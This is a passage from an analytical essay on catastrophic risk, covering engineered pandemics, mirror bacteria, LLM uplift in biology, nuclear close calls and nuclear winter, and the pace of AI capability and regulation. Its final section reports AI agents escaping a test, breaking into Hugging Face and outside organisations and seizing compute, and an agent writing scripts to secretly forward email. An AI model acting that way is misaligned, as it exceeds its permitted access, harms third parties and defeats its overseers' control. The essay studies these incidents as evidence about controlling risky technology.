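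The Oxford survey shows the same difference. According to *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, the survey's participants also estimated the chance that a pandemic would kill more than a billion people by 2100, with medians of 5% for a natural pandemic and 10% for an engineered one. They thought an engineered pandemic was twice as likely as a natural one to kill that many people, but 40 times as likely to kill everybody. Dividing the median for extinction by the median for more than a billion deaths is crude, but it suggests that they gave a natural pandemic of that size about a 1% chance of ending in extinction, and an engineered one about 20%.

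There is some reason for the gap, since natural selection works against a disease that kills all its hosts, but a person could design one to do so. That would take someone with both the skill and the wish to kill everybody, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state programme had directly tried to build a weapon that threatened humanity's survival. A pandemic might also cause an existential catastrophe without infecting everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe a "wildfire" scenario, in which a disease spreads so fast that food, water, power and policing break down and civilization collapses.

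### Mirror bacteria

In 2024, biologists warned about mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. All known life uses left-handed proteins and right-handed DNA, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems and the microbes that prey on bacteria recognise their targets largely by molecular shape, so the biologists feared that neither would stop a mirror bacterium.

They published their case that December in a four-page article in *Science* and a 299-page technical report. Several of them had hoped to create such organisms themselves. DeMarco's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that none of the 80 or 90 specialists who discussed the idea at a 2018 workshop thought it was a bad one. Kate Adamala, the warning's lead author, had held a large American grant for research on mirror cells, according to Mint's *AI has gotten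 away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*.

Mirror bacteria could avoid some of the limits on natural disease. A bacterium that multiplied in soil and water would not need human hosts, so it could keep infecting people no matter how many had died. The microbiologist David Relman, whom DeMarco quotes, fears a continuing risk of fatal infection and widespread extinctions.

These risks are inferred from known biology, because nobody has observed a mirror organism. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that such an organism would start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer of the nutrients around it. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report, adds that British scientific advisers see uncertainty in both directions, since the reversed structure that hides a mirror bacterium from the immune system may also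 make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells. The argument is strong enough to justify not creating a mirror organism, but it can't support an estimate of the probability of extinction.

Scientists still have time to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria, which the 2024 group thought were at least a decade away. DeMarco reports an estimate that making them would take 10 to 30 years and cost about half a billion dollars. The danger is therefore a transition risk. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which summarises a 2026 report by the research organisation RAND, argues for acting early because the first successful experiment might also make containment impossible, with few reliable warning signs beforehand. RAND recommends working with rival scientific powers, especially China, because one country's restraint would not stop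 another.

The voluntary halt has held so far, which Mint attributes to five conditions. The scientists agreed that nobody could contain the harm, they were few enough to coordinate, and the pioneers were willing to give up their own work. No commercial money had gone into the dangerous part of the field, and no state had staked its position on developing the technology first. Several of these conditions plainly do not hold for AI, and Mint set out to explain that contrast.

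The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful in ways that could seriously damage society. The ban expressly covers creating mirror organisms. The policy does not ban privately funded work; doing so would need further legislation. It also allows purely computational research unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part. Institutions that receive federal money must report dangerous research even if someone else pays for it.

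The policy should take effect in mid-November 2026, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). Experts in the article fear that it will restrict carefully regulated work and leave the country less prepared for natural outbreaks. They object to the wider rules on pathogens. There is much less disagreement about mirror organisms. In *More tedium to call out*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a critic of gain-of-function research, notes that even Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, two prominent defenders of it, concluded in June 2026 that the risks of mirror organisms far outweigh any benefits.

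### Do language models help beginners?

If dangerous biological work became easy enough, we could no longer rely on the restraint of a small group of specialists. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, might make it that easy by giving untrained people expert knowledge. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

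In one trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best AI models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The other half had only the internet.

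Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to show whether the models made a difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut a beginner's chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

The tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them, and a panel of experts and superforecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

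Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped somewhat. People who had them got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the main result, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone do laboratory work teaches more than reading about it.

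The effect is larger on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised beginners' accuracy on biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. This study and the laboratory study used different tasks, but together they suggest that the laboratory novices lacked more than knowledge.

Neither study measures the chance that a beginner could make a weapon. Hong and colleagues did not ask participants to equip a laboratory, obtain materials, or join the separate tasks into one process. These extra steps would make real success less likely. But the models in their study date from mid-2025, and they warn against treating the result as a worst case for newer models.

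Trained people may be the greater concern. AI developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. They report on these thresholds in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could substantially help well-resourced attackers. It also judged that the model had not reached its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, so outsiders have reason to want an independent check. Broad and Metz report that in September Anthropic said it had stopped several scientists from using its systems for research that might have led to biological weapons.

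The difference between known and novel weapons is especially important for extinction. A team that recreated a known pathogen might kill millions of people, but isolation, immunity and treatment would still protect some people, as they do in natural epidemics. An attacker who wanted to leave no survivors would probably need an organism unlike any in nature, and a beginner who manages to copy an existing virus is still very far from being able to make one.

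## Nuclear war: close calls and climate models

A nuclear catastrophe could happen with existing technology. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and they keep more than 2,000 warheads ready to launch at short notice. Evidence about whether they will fight a nuclear war comes from accidents, false alarms and crises, while evidence about whether such a war could end humanity comes mostly from models of fire, weather and crops.

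### Accidents and false alarms

A commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* counted 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026). An accident, such as the crash of a bomber carrying hydrogen bombs, mainly endangers people nearby. The close calls, about one every three years, are better evidence of how likely nuclear war is.

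One of the most serious close calls happened on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis. American destroyers dropped small explosive charges around the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface, not knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, and the heat on board was severe. By one crew member's account, which is more dramatic than others, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, talked him out of it.

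On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack. Someone had fed a training scenario into the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes, but fighter aircraft had already taken off.

The Soviet Union had a similar failure on 26 September 1983, when its new satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States wouldn't start a war with only five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the system. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

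It is hard to say how close any of these incidents came to war. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for radar to confirm the attack. But they would have had only minutes to decide, at a time when relations with the United States were very tense. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner a few weeks earlier. Researchers disagree even about which incidents to count. The Chatham House report *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis et al., 2014) lists 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002.

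### Turning close calls into a yearly risk

The simplest method multiplies two numbers:

yearly risk of war ≈ close calls per year × chance that a close call becomes a war

The Lancet count of 21 close calls in 63 years puts the first number at one-third per year. Nobody knows the second number, and the table below shows how much the result depends on it.

| Chance that a close call becomes a war | Yearly risk | Risk over a century | Chance of surviving all 21 close calls |
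|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3.3% | 97% | 11% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.33% | 28% | 81% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.033% | 3.3% | 98% |

The world's survival is some evidence against the top row, but it doesn't help much in choosing between the other two rows, which differ by a factor of ten.

A longer list of close calls might seem to prove that the danger is greater. It doesn't, because each one that passed without war is also evidence that people can usually stop them. A standard rule for estimating the chance of something that hasn't yet happened in n trials, Laplace's rule of succession, gives 1/(n + 2). Applied to the 21 close calls, it gives a yearly risk of

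(21 / 63) × (1 / 23) ≈ 1.4%

With only 10 close calls in the same 63 years, the answer would be 1.3%, and with 100 it would be 1.6%. The number of close calls has little effect on the result, which depends mostly on the length of the record. To learn more, researchers have to find out how near each incident came to disaster.

Some analysts therefore divide the path to war into steps. Martin Hellman (2008), an engineer at Stanford University, did this in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence*. He counted three events in 50 years that could have started a crisis like the one over Cuba, and assumed that one in three would do so. He then gave such a crisis a 10% to 50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and gave that use a 10% to 50% chance of leading to full-scale war:

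(3 / 50) × (1 / 3) × (0.1 to 0.5) × (0.1 to 0.5) ≈ 0.0002 to 0.005

This is 0.02% to 0.5% a year, or 2% to 39% over a century. The estimate covers only wars that begin with that kind of crisis, so the total risk should be higher. But the last two numbers are judgements, and informed people disagree about them. Together they imply a 1% to 25% chance that a Cuba-like crisis would end in full-scale war. Kennedy put the chance of war in 1962 at between one in three and even.

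Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler (2013) studied false alarms in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. In their model, alarms arrive at random and officers resolve most of them quickly. An alarm becomes dangerous if it is still unresolved when leaders have to decide whether to launch, especially during a crisis, when they are more likely to believe it. The yearly risks that the researchers considered plausible varied by more than a factor of 100.

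Part of the variation comes from missing records. Much of what researchers know concerns American forces, and governments often keep such incidents secret for decades. Conditions also change, so the Cold War rate may not apply today. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which tracks the world's arsenals, quotes nuclear weapons researcher Matt Korda in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). He warns that leaders in increasingly authoritarian nuclear states may not receive accurate information in a crisis.

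Analysts also interpret the same incident in opposite ways. The 1979 alarm could show that the system is unsafe, because a training scenario looked like an attack, or that it is safe, because officers found the mistake within minutes. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared these views using records of American nuclear operations. Optimists hold that training and backup systems can make even very dangerous technology reliable. Pessimists hold that serious accidents are unavoidable in complicated systems whose parts affect each other quickly, and that safety measures can themselves cause accidents. Sagan found more support for the pessimists. The 1979 alarm fits their theory well, because the training scenario was meant to make the warning crews more reliable.

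None of these methods accounts for a nuclear war that leaders start deliberately, or one that grows out of a conventional conflict. During four days of fighting in May 2025, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, according to SIPRI. Both governments then took steps to avoid escalation. The conflict might have been more dangerous than many incidents on the lists, even though it involved no known false alarm.

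### The arsenals after New START

SIPRI estimates that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, including 4,012 on missiles or with aircraft. Of these, 2,100 to 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. Russia and the United States held about 83% of the usable warheads.

The total number of nuclear warheads is far below its Cold War peak and has kept falling as Russia and the United States dismantle retired weapons. But *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that usable stockpiles grew by roughly 130 warheads in a year. China, whose arsenal is growing fastest, now has about 620 warheads. If it passes 1,000 by 2030, it will still have only about a quarter as many as either Russia or the United States has now. France has ordered an increase in its arsenal, and Britain plans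 one.

New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American arsenals, also expired on 5 February 2026. This left the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century, as the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) explains. The treaty, signed in 2010, had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. President Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year, but President Trump didn't take up the offer. Trump wanted China to join a new treaty, but China refused.

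Some contact has resumed. On the day the treaty expired, American and Russian officials agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue suspended since 2021. On 19 November 2026 the leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals. President Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that Russia and the United States make deep cuts before it negotiates. Xi also proposed a crisis-communication mechanism, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

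That proposal could reduce the risk from false alarms even if no country gives up a warhead, because an officer in Petrov's position faces much the same problem whether the other side has 1,000 missiles or 2,000. Limits on warheads matter more for how destructive a war could become.

### How smoke could cause a famine

Nuclear winter is global cooling and crop failure caused by smoke from burning cities. Many of the people who starved would be in countries that no weapon had hit.

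Heat from nuclear explosions ignites buildings, fuel and vegetation, and blast damage starts more fires. If there is enough to burn, the fires may merge into a firestorm, which draws in air from all sides and drives a column of smoke upwards. The smoke contains soot, or black carbon, which absorbs sunlight.

The effect on climate depends heavily on how high the soot rises. In the lower atmosphere, rain and contact with the ground remove it within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up over most inhabited regions, has almost no rain, so soot can stay there for years. Sunlight also warms the soot and the surrounding air, which can make both rise further.

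With less sunlight, land cools quickly and rainfall declines. Crops fail because of frost, drought or a short growing season. The ozone layer also thins, so more ultraviolet light reaches the ground when the smoke clears. How many people starve depends on food stocks and whether countries continue to trade.

In *Global food insecurity and famine*, Xia and colleagues (2022) simulated this chain with climate, crop and fishery models. They estimated how many people would lack food at the end of the second year if countries stopped trading food and everyone else got just enough to survive.

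| War | Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons | Direct deaths | Deaths from famine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan | 16 million tonnes | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan | 37 million tonnes | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| India and Pakistan | 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
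| United States and Russia | 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest war modelled, food production from crops and fishing falls by about 90% within three or four years. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a figure of more than two billion deaths for a war between two regional powers, but such a war could kill that many only if the powers used many weapons much larger than the Hiroshima bomb.

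The 4,400 weapons in the largest war are a little over half of the combined Russian and American stockpiles, but more than all nine nuclear states now have deployed, so the two sides would have to use some of their reserves. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, suggests that a country would be more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it. But its own scenario for a large war has only 2,000 warheads. The final row is therefore possible but close to a worst case.

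### The dispute over soot

Researchers broadly agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the world. They disagree about how much would get there.

*Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapon Exchange* (Reisner and colleagues, 2018), a study from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, modelled a war between India and Pakistan with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each. Reisner and colleagues simulated the fire after one explosion in detail and used the result for all 100. In the simulation, the fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but only about 0.2 million tonnes reached the stratosphere, one twenty-fifth of what Xia and colleagues assumed for a war of the same size. Reisner and colleagues concluded that such a war was very unlikely to cause a nuclear winter.

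Alan Robock, Owen Toon and Charles Bardeen (2019) objected in a published comment that Reisner's team had based its target on a suburb of Atlanta, which contains much less to burn than the crowded centre of a South Asian city. They also thought the 40-minute simulation was too short, because a large city fire can burn for hours. Reisner and colleagues responded with simulations that included more fuel and stood by their conclusion.

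A study from another weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, partly supports both sides. Benjamin Wagman and colleagues (2020) found that smoke from areas with little fuel stayed low and had little effect on the climate. With much more fuel, it rose high enough to cool the world for several years. The dispute therefore depends largely on how much fuel a modern city contains and how completely it would burn, which nobody has measured well.

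Past fires provide only partial tests. The Hiroshima bomb caused a firestorm but the Nagasaki bomb did not, and nobody measured how much soot from either city reached the stratosphere. In 1991 Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. The astronomer Carl Sagan had warned that such fires might disrupt farming across much of Asia, but the smoke stayed low. Smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017, however, rose from about 12 to 23 kilometres over two months as sunlight warmed it, which shows that smoke can keep rising once it is high enough. Neither case settles what a burning city would do, because the oil wells were scattered and forests do not burn like cities.

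Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, emphasises who employs the researchers. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have tended to doubt it. Severe cooling would make a first strike self-defeating, because the attacker's own population would starve even if the enemy never retaliated. Ross argues that this gives the weapons laboratories an interest in milder results, and he criticises them for not working with their civilian colleagues. University scientists who want disarmament may have an interest in severe ones. These motives are a good reason to demand shared tests, but we can't infer from them how much soot would rise, and the Livermore result doesn't clearly belong to either side.

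The National Academies did not choose between the teams. Their committee ran no models of its own and didn't assess radioactive fallout. It found that uncertainty accumulates at every step and is relatively greater for fires and emissions and for the effects on ecosystems and society. The committee recommended that different teams run their models on the same scenarios to find out why the results differ. A United Nations scientific panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

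The outcome of this dispute could change how nuclear war ranks. In the largest war in Xia's study, the explosions kill about 360 million people, or 4.5% of the present world population. That is less than half the forecasting tournament's 10% threshold for a global catastrophe. Fallout, untreated injuries and economic collapse would add to the toll, perhaps enormously. But even a war between the United States and Russia might not cross the threshold unless it caused severe cooling, which could raise the death toll to several times that level.

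### Would anyone survive, and would they recover?

Even in the worst case in the table, the number of survivors is far above the tournament's threshold for extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would severely weaken humanity's ability to respond to other threats.

One reason is that most of the likely targets are in the Northern Hemisphere, and the surrounding ocean would moderate the cooling in places such as New Zealand. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson (2022), in *Island Refuges for Surviving Nuclear Winter*, identified Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu as islands that might still produce enough food for their people. The islands would lose much of their usual trade, including imported fuel and fertiliser.

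The worst conditions would also pass as soot fell out of the stratosphere over about a decade, although the oceans could stay cooler for longer. As a rule of thumb, radiation from fallout drops to a tenth of its strength each time the time since the explosion increases sevenfold, so after two weeks it is about a thousandth as strong as it was after one hour. Some areas would stay contaminated for much longer, but people far from the targets could avoid lethal doses.

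Permanent collapse is harder to rule out. Survivors might lose the specialised knowledge, factories and institutions that industrial society needs, and a small or scattered population might take centuries to replace them. They would also have less coal and oil within easy reach than earlier generations had when they industrialised. Some states might keep their remaining weapons and fight again, or a harsh government might take control of the recovery and keep power permanently. A new disease or a rapid change in climate would be much more dangerous to people already short of food.

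Several of these worries have good answers. Metals are easier to recover from ruined cities than from ore, and many books and machines would survive. Farming arose independently in several parts of the world, so rebuilding a complex society doesn't depend on one lucky discovery. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill considers recovery very likely, though he worries about the loss of easily mined coal.

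Whether civilization could recover depends mostly on how many people survive and where. If Australia kept its farms, power stations and universities, the world would have lost billions of people but not industrial civilization. Permanent collapse would be more likely if even refuges like Australia broke down, perhaps because they could not replace imported fuel or parts. No past collapse has been global, so there is little evidence about how likely that is. It is reasonable to think that nuclear war probably would not be an existential catastrophe, but much less reasonable to be certain of it.

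### Eighty-one years of control

No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. The decades since are one of the few long tests of whether humanity can control a technology that could destroy civilization, and people disagree about how much credit humanity deserves for that record.

Some of the success came from skill. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link, and the United States fitted many of its weapons with electronic locks. After the 1979 alarm, the Americans moved their tests away from the live warning system. In each case people learned from a near-failure without suffering the catastrophe, which weakens the argument that trial and error cannot work for technologies whose failures are irreversible. But the learning was incomplete, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm at the same headquarters.

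Luck also played a part. Arkhipov could easily have been on another submarine. American leaders considered invading Cuba without knowing that Soviet troops there already had short-range nuclear weapons. Robert McNamara, then the defence secretary, later said that luck had prevented nuclear war.

To tell the two apart, we can ask whether another person in the same position would probably have stopped the incident too. Another crew probably would have in 1979, because any competent crew would have checked the satellites and radars. The same is probably not true of the submarine incident, if the crew member's account is right. Petrov's case is in between, because his judgement mattered, but so did the requirement that people, rather than satellites, decide how to respond.

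Survivorship bias is a smaller problem here than for extinction. A nuclear war would probably have left many people to record it, so the lack of one so far is evidence that the yearly risk has not been extremely high. But a risk of 0.33% a year, the middle row of the earlier table, would still have given the world about a 77% chance of reaching 2026 without a war. It would also make a war more likely than not within about 210 years.

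The history of nuclear weapons suggests that governments can restrain a dangerous technology for decades, even while they distrust each other, especially when it has few owners and everyone can see what failure would mean. But their control can weaken, as it did when New START expired.

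## Artificial intelligence: observed failures of control and the pace of regulation

AI is a current test of the claim that technology advances faster than people can control it, and a harder test than nuclear weapons. Nine governments own all the nuclear weapons and have had decades to learn how to handle them, while private companies build the most capable AI systems and replace them within months.

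### How fast AI systems improve

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays experts to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI agents, which are AI models that can use tools and work through many steps by themselves. A fitted curve predicts how often an agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time t. It has roughly this form:

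P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k)

H is the "50% time horizon", the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time at tasks a quarter as long as H. The horizon describes how hard a task is for people, not how long an agent can work alone, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

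According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the time horizon was about 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released less than three years later. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours.

The pace has also surprised people who study it professionally. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher writes that the 2019 to 2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The researcher's own forecasts for the year looked much too conservative after a month. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told the news site Axios that models are developing faster than people can anticipate. "We are just sailing in unknown waters," he said in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

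But these measurements are least reliable for the most capable systems. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured how long people took on just five of those and estimated the rest. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

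The rate of growth is easier to estimate than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a forum user called ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make each horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The reanalysis did not test whether METR had hired stronger experts for the harder tasks, a bias that could make the doubling time itself wrong.

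Equal proportional increases in the length of tasks AI systems can complete may not reflect equal gains in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks taking two minutes. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in time horizons after GPT-4 came from passing through this easier range.

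### The gap between tests and work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers a computer can check, unlike much real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often the company's agents succeeded at research tasks inside the company. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. By October the agents were succeeding about half the time at tasks of two to four hours, although the best horizon on METR's tests had passed 16 hours months earlier.

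The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even wider gap at a higher standard of reliability. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time at real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while projections from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer. His OpenAI figure includes an adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools that other analysts could reasonably make differently, but a modest correction would not close the gap.

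METR has begun testing judgement as well. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

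These results make the benchmark a poor guide to what AI can do in an ordinary office. But OpenAI's success rate on the longer tasks more than doubled in seven months, so the results don't show that progress is slow.

AI may also be speeding up its own development. After an investigation inside Anthropic, METR estimated in November that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi's survey of reactions to the study, quotes METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

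Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because METR had to leave out important evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow the process. Regulators would need that information to judge how much time they have.

### Sixteen months

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt to regulate the technology. Its duties for "high-risk" systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed most of them until December 2027, a delay of 16 months. If task length doubles every four months, it grows over that period by a factor of

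2^(16 / 4) = 2^4 = 16

A horizon of 16 hours would become 256 hours, or more than six working weeks. The doubling time of four months is a round figure close to METR's estimate since 2023, and the result depends heavily on the period used to measure the trend.

| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | about 44 times |
| 4 months | Round figure | 16 times |
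| 131 days | METR's trend since 2023 | about 13 times |
| 196 days | METR's trend since 2019 | about 6 times |

All four rows depend on the trend continuing, which nobody can guarantee. The comparison is also a little unfair to the EU, because the postponed duties mainly concern uses such as recruitment, credit and policing. Separate rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, so the delay doesn't leave companies free to release a rogue agent.

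American rules are slower or weaker. Illinois will begin auditing AI developers in 2028. The accord that President Trump and leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. Trump has said he does not want restrictions that would put the United States behind China. But *Doomsday tech*, an article from the news agency AFP published in Prothom Alo, reports that the hacking abilities of recent models have worried his government enough to delay some releases.

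Competition can also lead companies to abandon voluntary promises. Anthropic once pledged to halt development if it could not control the risks of its models. It removed the pledge in 2026, arguing that less cautious rivals would dominate the industry if it paused alone. Von Neumann expected a one-sided ban to create this kind of race.

Delay may also make later rules more expensive, as Collingridge warned. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its staff.

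So there is good evidence for a pacing problem in AI, but it doesn't show how dangerous the gap is, because task length doesn't measure danger. Deleting a company's backups might take a person one minute and still do more harm than proving a theorem, which might take months. Danger depends on what a system has access to, what it tries to do, and how quickly people can notice and reverse the damage. In the capability-control formula introduced earlier, task length is evidence about only part of C_AI, and C_control could be rising as well.

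Even the 50% success rate that defines the time horizon is hard to translate into danger, because repeated attempts at a task aren't independent. If they were, an attacker with a 50% chance each time would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. But when METR tested GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third of them and always failed at another third, so repeated attempts would have helped only with the rest. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* makes the usual, broader objection to measuring AI progress, which is that benchmarks can rank models but can't establish how many times better one is than another, because a small increase in score could reflect a large gain in real capability, or the reverse.

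### The breaches of 2026

Actual failures are better evidence about control. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity problems when some of them escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later described their actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the tests. According to the Hindustan Times article *'Significant loss of control'*, the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. The article quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure.

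Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. On 18 November OpenAI reported that an agent, after a reset of its working memory, had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. OpenAI suspects the cause was training meant to help models resist hidden instructions in the text they read. If so, a safety measure caused the unsafe behaviour, as in the false alarm of 1979.

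OpenAI responded by halting training of its latest models for two weeks in August and resuming under tighter controls. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that the company had shelved the planned release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. The time OpenAI's researchers recorded on safety and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) rose by 77% between January and September, and much of the increase came after the July breach.

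The July breach is reassuring if the standard is the kind of trial and error that made boilers safer. Everybody survived, and the companies and independent researchers examined the breach in detail, so it is fair to say that correction worked. It was also expensive, because it meant stopping the training of a company's main product, which companies don't do lightly.

The companies might not correct a more dangerous failure in time. OpenAI noticed the activity six days after the intrusion ended, which was soon enough only because the damage was limited and repairable. Six days might have been too long if the failure had involved a self-spreading pathogen. The company could not fully explain the failure it reported in November. The corrections also depended on its own willingness to stop when a rival could have kept going.

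Whether the July incident counts as loss of control depends partly on the definition. Russell says it does. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system, and OpenAI's control was plainly unreliable that week. But people regained control, whereas the existential argument concerns a failure they could not reverse, which has not happened.

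A growing list of incidents may also reflect heavier use of AI systems rather than weaker control over them. OpenAI's median researcher used 62% more agent time in October than in September, measured at list prices. If each unit of use carried the same risk, incidents would also increase by about 62%. Judging whether control is getting better or worse requires knowing how many breaches occur per million runs and how severe they are.

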